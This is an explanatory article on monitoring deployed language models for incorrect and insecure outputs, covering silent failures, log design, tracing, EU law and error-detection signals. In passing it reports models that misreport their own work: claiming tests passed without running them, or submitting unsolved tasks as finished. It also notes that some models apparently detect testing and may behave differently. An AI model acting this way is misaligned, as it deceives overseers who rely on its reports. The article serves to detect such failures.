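# Monitoring deployed language models for wrong and insecure outputs

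## What monitoring in production means and why errors go unnoticed

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer customers, write software and summarise documents in many organisations. Some of their output is wrong, and the tools engineers use to monitor ordinary software mostly fail to detect these errors. Monitoring in production means observing a model's outputs while it serves real users, to find the bad ones, estimate how common they are and notice when that frequency changes.

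In a hypothetical example, an online furniture shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, but its support assistant, a language model that answers from the shop's help pages, still uses an old copy of the returns page. On day 40, a customer asks whether a chair can go back, and the assistant replies that it can, for a full refund. The customer types "thanks" and closes the chat. The shop's technical dashboard looks normal because the service was up, the reply took less than two seconds, and the server returned HTTP 200, the code for a successful web request. The customer learns of the mistake when the warehouse refuses the chair. By then, several hundred other people may have received the same answer.

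A silent failure occurs when a system delivers a bad output while its technical measures (speed, availability, error codes) all look normal. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an example in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible.

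The furniture shop's error came from a stale page, but errors can also come from the software around a model that works properly. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a fault they found while stress-testing a gateway, the layer that passes requests from an application to several model providers. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, each read the history, added a turn and wrote it back, and the later write erased the earlier one. Turns went missing from the model's context and its answers got worse, but every request still returned HTTP 200. Pandey and Singh work for a vendor and their catalogue has only five entries, but their distinction between loud and silent failures is useful. A loud failure sets off an alarm and engineers usually fix it within hours or days, whereas nothing prompts anyone to look for a silent one.

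Language models can also hide an error by turning it into readable prose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system. In one case, a logging bug put an error page into stored data. The model found error messages where news should have been and wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this out as a routine digest, and its 4,286 automated tests kept passing. About 70% of the failures were found by a person looking at the output, after going unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. These figures probably understate the problem, because the reader was presumably the system's own builder, who knows far better than a shop's customer what normal output looks like, and because the count omits failures that nobody has discovered yet.

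### Monitoring, testing and filtering

Testing before release runs a model on inputs someone has picked, usually with the correct answers at hand. The furniture shop's assistant could have answered two hundred test questions about returns correctly, because 60 days was the rule at the time. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why a good test result does not carry over to use. Controlled settings leave out most of what real users do, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Researchers have also found that some models detect when they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. Tests are much better at stopping an error from coming back. When Wu reviewed 15 incidents, the system's automated checks had prevented none of them, but checks written afterwards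 would block a repeat of 87% of them.

A filter, which engineers often call a guardrail, sits between the model and the user and blocks an output before delivery. It has to judge each output separately, in a fraction of a second, with the information at hand. Monitoring can take longer, so a reviewer may spend twenty minutes on one answer, look up last month's rule, or compare this week's answers with last week's. The same software can do both jobs. For example, a grader (a language model that judges a model's outputs) may block answers and later score a stored sample of them. But a filter keeps no record of the bad outputs it lets through, so a deployer (the organisation that offers the model to users) still needs monitoring to learn how well its filter works.

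In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues. They define monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, of a system in "at least partial working operation", so a pilot with fifty employees counts. They began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, then held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. They then followed up citations and participants' suggestions, which brought the total to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, which produced six categories.

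| Category | Question in the NIST report | What the furniture shop might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of return questions that get the current rule |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers can follow an answer and see where it comes from |
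| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether a stranger can coax out someone else's order |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether answers respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Effects on shoppers generally, if many shops use such assistants |

The shop's dashboard covered only the operational row. The categories record what practitioners talk about, and the method behind them does not test whether deployers that adopt them catch more errors. They also overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong refund rule could go under functionality or under human factors, because the definition of human factors mentions high-quality outputs. Insecure outputs are harder to place. The security category covers attacks on a system and misuse of it, but a model can write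 unsafe code for an honest programmer without either occurring.

### Kinds of incorrect and insecure output

An incorrect output may be false, as when the assistant describes a pine table as oak. It may be unsupported by its source, such as a summary of a supplier's contract that mentions a late-delivery penalty that is not in the contract. It may be out of date, like the 60-day rule. Or it may misreport the model's own work, as when a coding assistant reports that all tests passed although it never ran them.

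Each of these errors takes different evidence to detect. Catching the false description requires ground truth, the correct answer to compare with the output. Checking the summary requires only the contract itself. The 60-day answer matches the page the assistant was reading, so a reviewer who compares the two will pass it, and only the page's date shows the problem. The claim about the tests may read exactly like a true one, so a reviewer can check it only against a record of what the assistant did.

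Insecure outputs expose whoever uses or receives them:

- Vulnerable code: a login form that pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command, so that a stranger can type commands of their own.
- An invented package name: an instruction to install a software library that does not exist, under a name that an attacker can register and fill with malicious code.
- Unsafe configuration advice: a suggestion to cure an access error by making a storage folder public.
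- Leaked private data: one customer's delivery address in an answer to another customer.

Several of these outputs work. The login form logs people in and the public folder no longer gives an access error, so the person who asked has every reason to be pleased. An output can also be both incorrect and insecure. Some of the fabrications that Wu recorded were instructions for repairing the computer's operating system to fix a problem it did not have.

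### Why users do not raise the alarm

Users often give no sign that a model has failed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models labeled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was visible in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. A monitoring system that relies on complaints, corrections or angry wording would have caught about one failure in eight.

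Those figures use a broad definition of failure, which includes a plausible answer to a question the user had not meant to ask. More importantly, 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so those users had no later message in which to object. Even in the longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users tend to be expert and mistakes are comparatively easy to verify.

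A review by Blanchard and colleagues separates four steps in catching an error. The user must suspect that an answer may be wrong, check it, find the error, and change the decision because of it. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only the last step. Cited sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, apparently by making them easier to check, while explanations on their own could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. A general warning that an assistant can make mistakes, which is the easiest measure for a company to adopt, had weak and mixed effects. In one experiment it did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Few of these studies looked at real company-backed assistants, so the size of the effect in a shop or a clinic is uncertain. Advice from a model may also make users less likely to suspect an error in the first place. In *AI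 advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received such advice became less willing to say that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

However, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness that these systems make mistakes. Many respondents said that they check the output, for instance against other sources online. People probably check less than they report, and even a user who finds an error may correct it without telling the deployer.

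Work from agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using tools, can mislead by looking finished, just as an answer can mislead by sounding confident. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) covers four models, each run five times on each of 50 coding tasks. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 (a model from 2025) submitted work in all five runs but never solved the task. These tasks accounted for 68% of its unsuccessful runs, and a deployer that counts submitted work as completed would have scored every run on them as a success. The equivalent share for the other models ranged from 16% for Gemini to 80% for Llama 4. Gemini's figure was lower partly because it submitted nothing on some tasks, which at least lets the deployer see that something went wrong.

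### Fixing the severity and the unit first

Before anyone measures an error rate they have to say what they are counting. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. A response usually contains several, and a conversation several responses. OpenAI's figures for real ChatGPT traffic in 2025, in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, show how much hangs on the choice:

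| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

On the same traffic, the newer model's share of wrong claims was slightly more than a third of the older model's, and its share of responses with a major error was less than a quarter of the older model's. Both measures are fair ways to describe the improvement.

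The figures in that table depend heavily on the word "major". The same chart gives o3 an average of 7.7 correct claims per response, which implies close to nine claims in all and about one wrong claim per response. Yet only 22% of responses had a major error. Either most of the wrong claims were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses, and the published figures do not separate the two. The error rate is also higher when counted per conversation. If 5% of responses are bad and the errors fall independently, a conversation of ten responses has a 40% chance of containing at least one bad response.

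Severity levels should also be defined in advance. If the furniture shop's reviewers decide what counts as serious after seeing the answers, even honest reviewers can change the error rate. A workable rule might treat a wrong colour name as minor, a wrong refund rule as major, and revealing another customer's address as critical, with a separate error rate for each level.

Refusals to answer raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and gave no specific answer to the other 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. The two models gave nearly the same share of correct answers, but o4-mini answered almost three times as many questions wrongly. As a share of attempted answers only, the error rates are 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini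 and 76% for o4-mini. Each figure is correct, but a deployer that switches from one measure to another between quarters will report a change in the error rate even if the model's behavior has stayed the same.

### Why most flags can be false

Once the unit is settled, a deployer can run a check that flags some of its outputs as possibly bad. Suppose the shop's assistant gives 1,000 responses, of which 20 are bad, and the check is fairly good.

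| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good responses | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all responses that are bad, here 2%. Recall is the share of bad responses that the check flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of good responses that it doesn't flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are bad, here 18 of 67, or 27%. So nearly three in four flags are false, even though the check classifies at least 90% of both bad and good responses correctly.

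The reason is that good responses outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. A small slip on a very large group yields more flags than near-perfect performance on a tiny one. In general, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and specificity $s$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + (1-s)(1-b)}$$

With the same check, precision would be 82% at a base rate of 20% and 3.5% at a base rate of 0.2%. At the original base rate of 2%, specificity would have to rise from 95% to a little over 98% for even half of the flags to be genuine.

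The check flagged 6.7% of responses when only 2% were bad, so the share of flagged responses is a poor estimate of the error rate. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because this check classified 94.9% of the responses correctly, while one that never flagged anything would have classified 98% correctly. Recall can't be calculated from the flagged responses alone, because the two bad responses that the check missed are among the 933 it didn't flag. The flags are still useful to a reviewer, who would find 18 bad responses by reading the 67 flagged ones but only one or two by reading 67 picked at random.

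### Why stronger models still need monitoring

Models have become much more reliable. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the old one-message conversations, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. They also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because no user read the new answers and so none could have complained about them.

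A test of consistency gives better evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) put 544 simple questions to 18 current models. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, such as the same puzzle with the names changed. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to be right on all 16 tries at a family, four per variant, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

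Each model tried each question six times, and the score for a question is the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct. A single failure in six lowers that chance to one third, and the scores for the four variants are multiplied together. If errors were scattered at random, models that are right about 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right, four on each variant, only about 60% of the time. They did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

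Both kinds of failure can get past testing before release. If a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, it can pass the test by luck and then fail the next customer who asks. A question that the model always gets wrong is easier to catch, but only if the test includes that exact question. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the question families with any failure had it in just one of the four variants, so a test that used one of the other three would have missed it. Wrong answers also don't reliably come with a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's.

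The 86% figure does not predict how a support assistant will perform, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the models worked without tools or follow-up messages. People working alone and without aids got 91% of the original questions right on one attempt. Even so, a deployed assistant with a low error rate can give many wrong answers because it handles so many questions. At 98% correct, a service that gives 50,000 answers a day gives 1,000 wrong ones. If a better model cuts that to 100, the check from the table above will flag about 90 of them along with roughly 2,500 good answers, so each error will be harder for reviewers to find than before.

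## Recording outputs so that they can be checked later

When the warehouse refuses the chair, the furniture shop has to find out what its assistant told the customer, why it gave that answer, and who else received it. The dashboard kept only response times and status codes, which don't help with any of this. The table lists the fields a usable log record needs, the question each helps answer, and the entry for the chair. In this example, the 30-day rule took effect on 1 September.

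| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What did the user ask? | Whether a chair bought 40 days ago can go back |
| Output as delivered | What did the recipient read? | Yes, within 60 days, for a full refund |
| Time | Which facts were true at that moment? | 10 November 2026, 14:02 UTC |
| Model requested, and model that answered | Did the supplier change the model? | General name, and dated version |
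| Prompt version | Which standing instructions did the model have? | Version 14 |
| Sampling settings | How much could the answer vary between tries? | Temperature 0.7, no seed |
| Retrieved documents | What evidence did the model have? | Returns page, version of 3 March, match score 0.91 |
| Tool calls | What did the model look up or do? | Order lookup, purchase on 1 October |
| Filter decisions | Did a check see this output, and what did it decide? | Passed, filter version 5 |
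| Recipient identifier | Who needs the correction? | Code that leads to the customer's order |

The record has two model names because a deployer often requests a model by a general name and the supplier chooses which version replies. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of standard field names for such records, has a field for each, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples. If the deployer logs only the general name, a supplier's update can change the answers while the logged name stays the same.

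The operator has to store each answer as the user saw it, because a reviewer who repeats the question may get a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and fixing the seed (the number that starts the random process) makes the same answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the log copies the model's reply before a filter rewrites part of it, reviewers will judge an answer that nobody received.

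The request that reaches the model can also differ from what the customer typed. In the gateway fault that Pandey and Singh described, the model received a conversation with turns missing. The gap would appear only in a log of what the model received, because a log of what the customer typed would look complete.

### Telling a retrieval fault from a generation fault

The shop's assistant first picks passages from the help pages, a step called retrieval, and the model then writes an answer from them. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) argue that deployers have to assess the two steps separately to tell whether a poor answer came from missing or irrelevant passages or from how the model used good ones.

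With the full record, a reviewer can compare the rule in force on 10 November, the text that the search returned, and the answer:

| Text the search returned | Answer | Fault | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old page, 60 days | 60 days | Retrieval | Replace the old copy |
| Current page, 30 days | 60 days | Generation | Change the prompt or the model |
| Both pages | 60 days | Both: the search supplied a conflict and the model chose wrongly | Remove the old copy, and tell the model to prefer the newer page |
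| Nothing about returns | 60 days | Both: the search missed the page and the model answered without evidence | Improve the search, and tell the model to admit when it has no source |

The chair belongs in the first row. To confirm this, the reviewer can replace the old page with the current one and run the same request ten times with the same model, prompt and settings. If all ten answers give 30 days, replacing the old copy will probably fix the error.

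A less detailed record could lead the reviewer to the wrong row. The OpenTelemetry conventions specify at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. If the shop stored only those, the reviewer would look up the returns page by its identifier, find today's text with the 30-day rule, and wrongly conclude that the model had ignored its source. The shop would then rewrite a working prompt and leave the old copy in place. The score of 0.91 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it measures how well a passage matches the question, and an outdated page about returns matches about as well as a current one. The shop therefore needs to log the version of each page, or a fingerprint computed from its text, and keep the old versions as long as it keeps the records that refer to them.

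### Following one request across services and agents

Several programs help to produce the answer about the chair, among them the chat window, the search service, the supplier's model, the order database and the filter. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives such programs a common way to record what they do. Each operation produces a span, a small record with a start time, an end time and named fields. All spans from one request carry the same trace identifier, and each also holds the identifier of the span that started it. When one service calls another it passes these identifiers along, usually in the header of the request, so that the second service can attach its own span in the right place. The result is a tree:

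```
invoke_agent returns-assistant
├── retrieval help-pages
├── chat (the model asks for an order lookup)
├── execute_tool order_lookup
├── chat (the model writes the answer)
└── output filter (the shop's own addition)
```

The shop has to add the last line itself. As of April 2026, the conventions for model calls had no field for a deployer's filter decision, the prompt version or the recipient. They have an error field, but programs fill it in only when an operation fails, so no span behind the wrong answer shows an error.

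OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to agents. Suppose the assistant hands the case to a second agent, which prints a return label. If the two share a trace, a reviewer can follow the label back to the answer that caused it. Traces matter more for agents than for simple assistants because an agent's final message can hide many failures. Naveed and colleagues list endless loops, invalid tool inputs, half-finished tasks and correct answers reached through an unsafe action.

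A trace usually covers one request, so a separate conversation identifier is needed to link a customer's first question to a complaint three messages later. OpenTelemetry's standard tools record this identifier when it is readily available, but developers who manage the conversation history themselves have to add it.

These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release there. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and replaced separate events for each message with three fields for the instructions, the input and the output. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry said that tools built for version 1.36 or earlier should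 keep the old names unless the user chooses the new ones. Two services in the same company can therefore log the same fact under different names, and a search for the new name will miss the older service's records without showing an error.

Wrong outputs are harder to trace when each service keeps its own partial log with no shared identifier. Engineers must match records by time, which fails when two customers ask about returns in the same second or the services' clocks disagree. The logs also end up with different deletion dates. If the search service keeps its log for a week and the chat service keeps its log for three months, engineers can't tell retrieval faults from generation faults after the first week.

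When services sample their records independently, they rarely keep a complete trace of a request. If four services each keep a random 10% of their records, the chance that all four keep a given request is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If the first service instead chooses which requests to keep and passes that choice along with the trace identifier, one request in ten has a complete trace.

Shared identifiers can't link logs that different companies hold and don't share. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information about a deployed system. A deployer can't inspect its supplier's servers, but it can log the response identifier returned with each answer and quote it when asking the supplier to investigate. Naveed and colleagues found no source among their 94 that monitored an entire production system, so deployers have few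 published examples to follow.

### What each economy rules out

Full logs cost money and contain personal data, so deployers have good reasons to keep less. But each way of keeping less makes some later check impossible.

If the shop logs a random 5% of its answers, it can still estimate how often the assistant is wrong, but it can't identify most of the people who received a particular error. It will probably have no record of a rare error, such as a single answer that reveals another customer's address. An error has to occur 59 times before the shop has a 95% chance of recording it at least once, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

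Tracing software often decides whether to keep a trace when the request arrives, before there is any output to check. A deployer can instead decide after the answer is complete, keeping every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. The log then needs to show which rule admitted each record, or the flagged answers will inflate the measured error rate. A compromise that takes less storage is to keep the text for only a sample of answers, but the time, recipient code and document versions for all of them. In the chair example, that would be enough to list everyone whose answer drew on the old returns page.

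Some deployers may prefer to store scores instead of text, such as a grader's rating of how well an answer fits its source. Scores take up little space and reveal less about the customer. Without the text, however, nobody can later check the grader against a human reader, run a better grader on the same answers, or search old outputs for a newly discovered kind of error. The OpenTelemetry conventions leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. A deployer that installs standard tools and keeps the default settings may therefore record the model name, token count (a measure of text length) and timing for every answer, but not the text of the answer.

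Removing personal data before storage can prevent reviewers from finding leaks. Once software has replaced an address with the word "ADDRESS", a reviewer can't tell whether it belonged to the customer in the chat or to someone else. The deployer can check for leaks before removing the data and store the result, or it can replace each person's details with a consistent code and keep the key elsewhere. Careless removal can also delete facts that a reviewer needs, such as the purchase date in a question about returns. Even after removal, the person may still be identifiable. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on agents that timestamps and activity details can help outsiders identify a user even when the identifier alone reveals nothing.

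The retention period has to be longer than the time it takes to discover an error. Some of the silent failures Wu recorded went unnoticed for up to 60 days. If a shop deletes its logs after 30 days and finds such an error on day 60, it can trace only the people who received it in the second month. It also can't compare this November's answers with last November's. One remedy is to delete the text early, keep the versions, codes and verdicts for longer, and copy the affected records to a separate store as soon as someone suspects a fault.

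Deployers also need to take care over who can read the recorded text. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then study timings without reading conversations. But if only engineers can open the text store, the returns staff who know the rules can't judge the answers. If nobody outside the team can open it, no one else can check the error rate the team reports. Sharing the logs with outsiders has legal limits, since the logs may contain personal data that the deployer can't share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Suppliers with zero-retention contracts keep no text. Analysis that reports only on large groups of conversations protects individuals' privacy but hides individual errors.

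### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, requires log-keeping only for systems that it classes as high-risk. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and safety-related AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about furniture returns is in neither group. Under the Act, a system's provider is the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market.

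In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Start |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | The provider keeps these logs for at least six months | Same dates |
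| 26 | The deployer monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on performance after sale | 2 August 2026 |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where Article 12(3) requires logs to record the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems it doesn't specify prompts, outputs or retrieved documents, so a provider might satisfy Article 12 with a log that has too little detail to diagnose a wrong output. The retention duties in Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so a deployer's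 six-month duty doesn't apply to logs held by its supplier.

Article 72 goes further, requiring providers to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. An explanatory recital to the Act adds that this should include interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The European Union did not postpone Article 72, so it formally applies now, but it probably binds almost nobody yet because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption covers Article 72. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a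 voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027.

Data-protection law already applies in full. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires, and it sets no fixed number of days. The AI Act leaves these rules intact, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. Until the AI Act's logging duties start, a deployer needs another legal reason for storing conversations, such as a legitimate interest in finding errors. It must also be able to justify how long it keeps them, which is easier if it can show how long errors usually take to surface. Customers can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. The deployer should keep a count of deleted records so that anyone using its later error rates knows how much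 of the log is missing.

The European Union's July regulation also lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, order a company under its supervision to retain all the data the office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. This power already applies. The office's remit includes most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. An order can stop scheduled deletions, but it can't recover conversations the company has already deleted.

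## Signals of error from the model itself

A complete log of the furniture shop assistant's answers doesn't show which were wrong. If the assistant gives 50,000 answers a day, reviewers can read only a small share, so they need a way to pick out the answers most likely to be wrong. Four signals from the model can help.

| Signal | Access it needs | Extra cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
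| Token probabilities | The supplier returns them with the answer | Almost none | Wrong answers that the model wrote with high probability |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | Permission to send the same request again | Several more answers, and a comparison of their meanings | The same wrong answer every time |
| Internal activations | The inner workings of the model, or of another model that reads the answer | Little to run, but a lot to label training examples | Kinds of error that the training examples left out |
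| Written reasoning trace | The full trace | A second model to read it | Mistakes that leave no sign in the trace |

None of these signals compares the answer with the facts. The assistant that told the customer the chair could be returned within 60 days was copying an old returns page. It probably gave "60" a high probability, it would have written the same on every further try, and any reasoning would have followed correctly from the page. All four signals would probably have missed the error. The signals work better when a model makes up missing information, such as a date that appears in none of its sources. To catch errors like the one about the chair, a deployer needs other checks, such as graders that search for evidence.

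Studies of these signals usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but a deployer can't work out from it how many flags will be false.

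### Token probabilities

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and then picks one. The usual error score averages the negative logarithm of the probabilities of the $n$ chosen tokens:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

The average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens and its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to that average, both rise when the model picks tokens that had a low probability. The model already calculates the token probabilities, so these measures take almost no extra computation, but the deployer has to request the probabilities and store them with the answer. Some suppliers don't return them.

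Averaging over an answer's tokens can hide a single doubtful word. Suppose a model gives 99 of an answer's 100 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other, the year in a date, a probability of 0.10. The average negative log-probability is 0.033, compared with 0.010 if every token had a probability of 0.99, and perplexity rises only from 1.01 to 1.03. The lowest probability falls from 0.99 to 0.10, which is much easier to spot. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of summarising token probabilities and found that the lowest value in each step of the text was the most informative.

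Token probabilities were a weak signal of error in a test where Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved maths problems. The test compared them with the scores of a separate model trained to judge each step of a solution. When both methods were set to flag about 30% of correct solutions by mistake, the separate model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, and the token probabilities caught about half.

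A correct answer can look doubtful because it has many natural phrasings, each with a low probability. For example, "You have 30 days" and "returns close after a month" mean the same thing, but probability is split between them.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model that has made up a fact often makes up a different one when asked again. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a version published in *Nature* in 2024 made it a standard baseline.

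The deployer sends the same request several times, with a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If $P(C_i)$ is the share of answers in group $i$, and there are $K$ groups, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

Suppose a customer asks when the company opened its first shop, and the help pages don't give the year. Of ten answers, seven say 1987, two say 1978 and one says 1991:

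$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the highest value for ten answers. If all ten answers were 1987, the value would be 0 even if the shop opened in 1978, so the error would go undetected.

This version needs only the text of the answers, while others also need token probabilities to weight the groups. All of them give one score per question, so the customer who read 1987 and the customer who read 1991 get the same score. Entropy can also be high when every suggestion is fine, as with a request for a chair that suits a small kitchen.

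Ten answers cost roughly ten times as much as one, and they make 45 pairs to compare. A deployer can save money by running the check overnight on a sample of its log, if the log includes the full request with its retrieved documents.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They gave trivia and science questions to four models, and sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. If all 16 answers had the same meaning, they called the error self-consistent. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, about as good as guessing or worse, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors. It can do worse than guessing because the right answers sometimes varied in meaning, while the self-consistent wrong answers didn't.

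Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five samples will all agree 59% of the time and ten samples 35% of the time. If it always gives that answer, more samples won't reveal the error.

Tan and colleagues also found that the larger of their 2024 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Kelly and colleagues found that the errors of current models cluster on particular questions, which suggests a similar pattern, although the wrong answers to a given question may have differed. So the errors that remain in a good model may be the ones this method is worst at finding.

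A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) built systems that decline to answer when the error score is too high, and tuned each threshold to keep the error rate among the remaining answers below a target. With one 8-billion-parameter model on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores couldn't bring that rate down to 15% unless the system declined almost everything. To see why, suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers have an entropy of exactly 0 and 90 of those 600 are wrong. No threshold can separate these 600 answers, so if the system gives any of them, about 15% of those are likely to be wrong.

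*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes that existing detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness. It also reports more than 50% inconsistency on a medical benchmark when the prompt was varied. Rewording a question may therefore expose some errors that repeating it verbatim would miss, though a model can also be wrong in every wording.

As another remedy, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes methods that combine semantic entropy with the token probabilities of all the sampled answers, because each signal can catch errors that the other misses. Errors that were both consistent and highly probable remained hard to identify.

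### Probes on internal activations

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a probability that the text is wrong. Running a probe takes very little compute, but someone must first train it on labelled examples. A deployer can read a model's activations only if it runs the model itself.

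*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using the same answers and labels for each method. The table shows the AUROC of six of these methods on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024.

| Method | Questions | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Code | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model how sure it is | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
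| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Similarity of repeated answers (SelfCheck-BERT) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Probe trained on labelled answers (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
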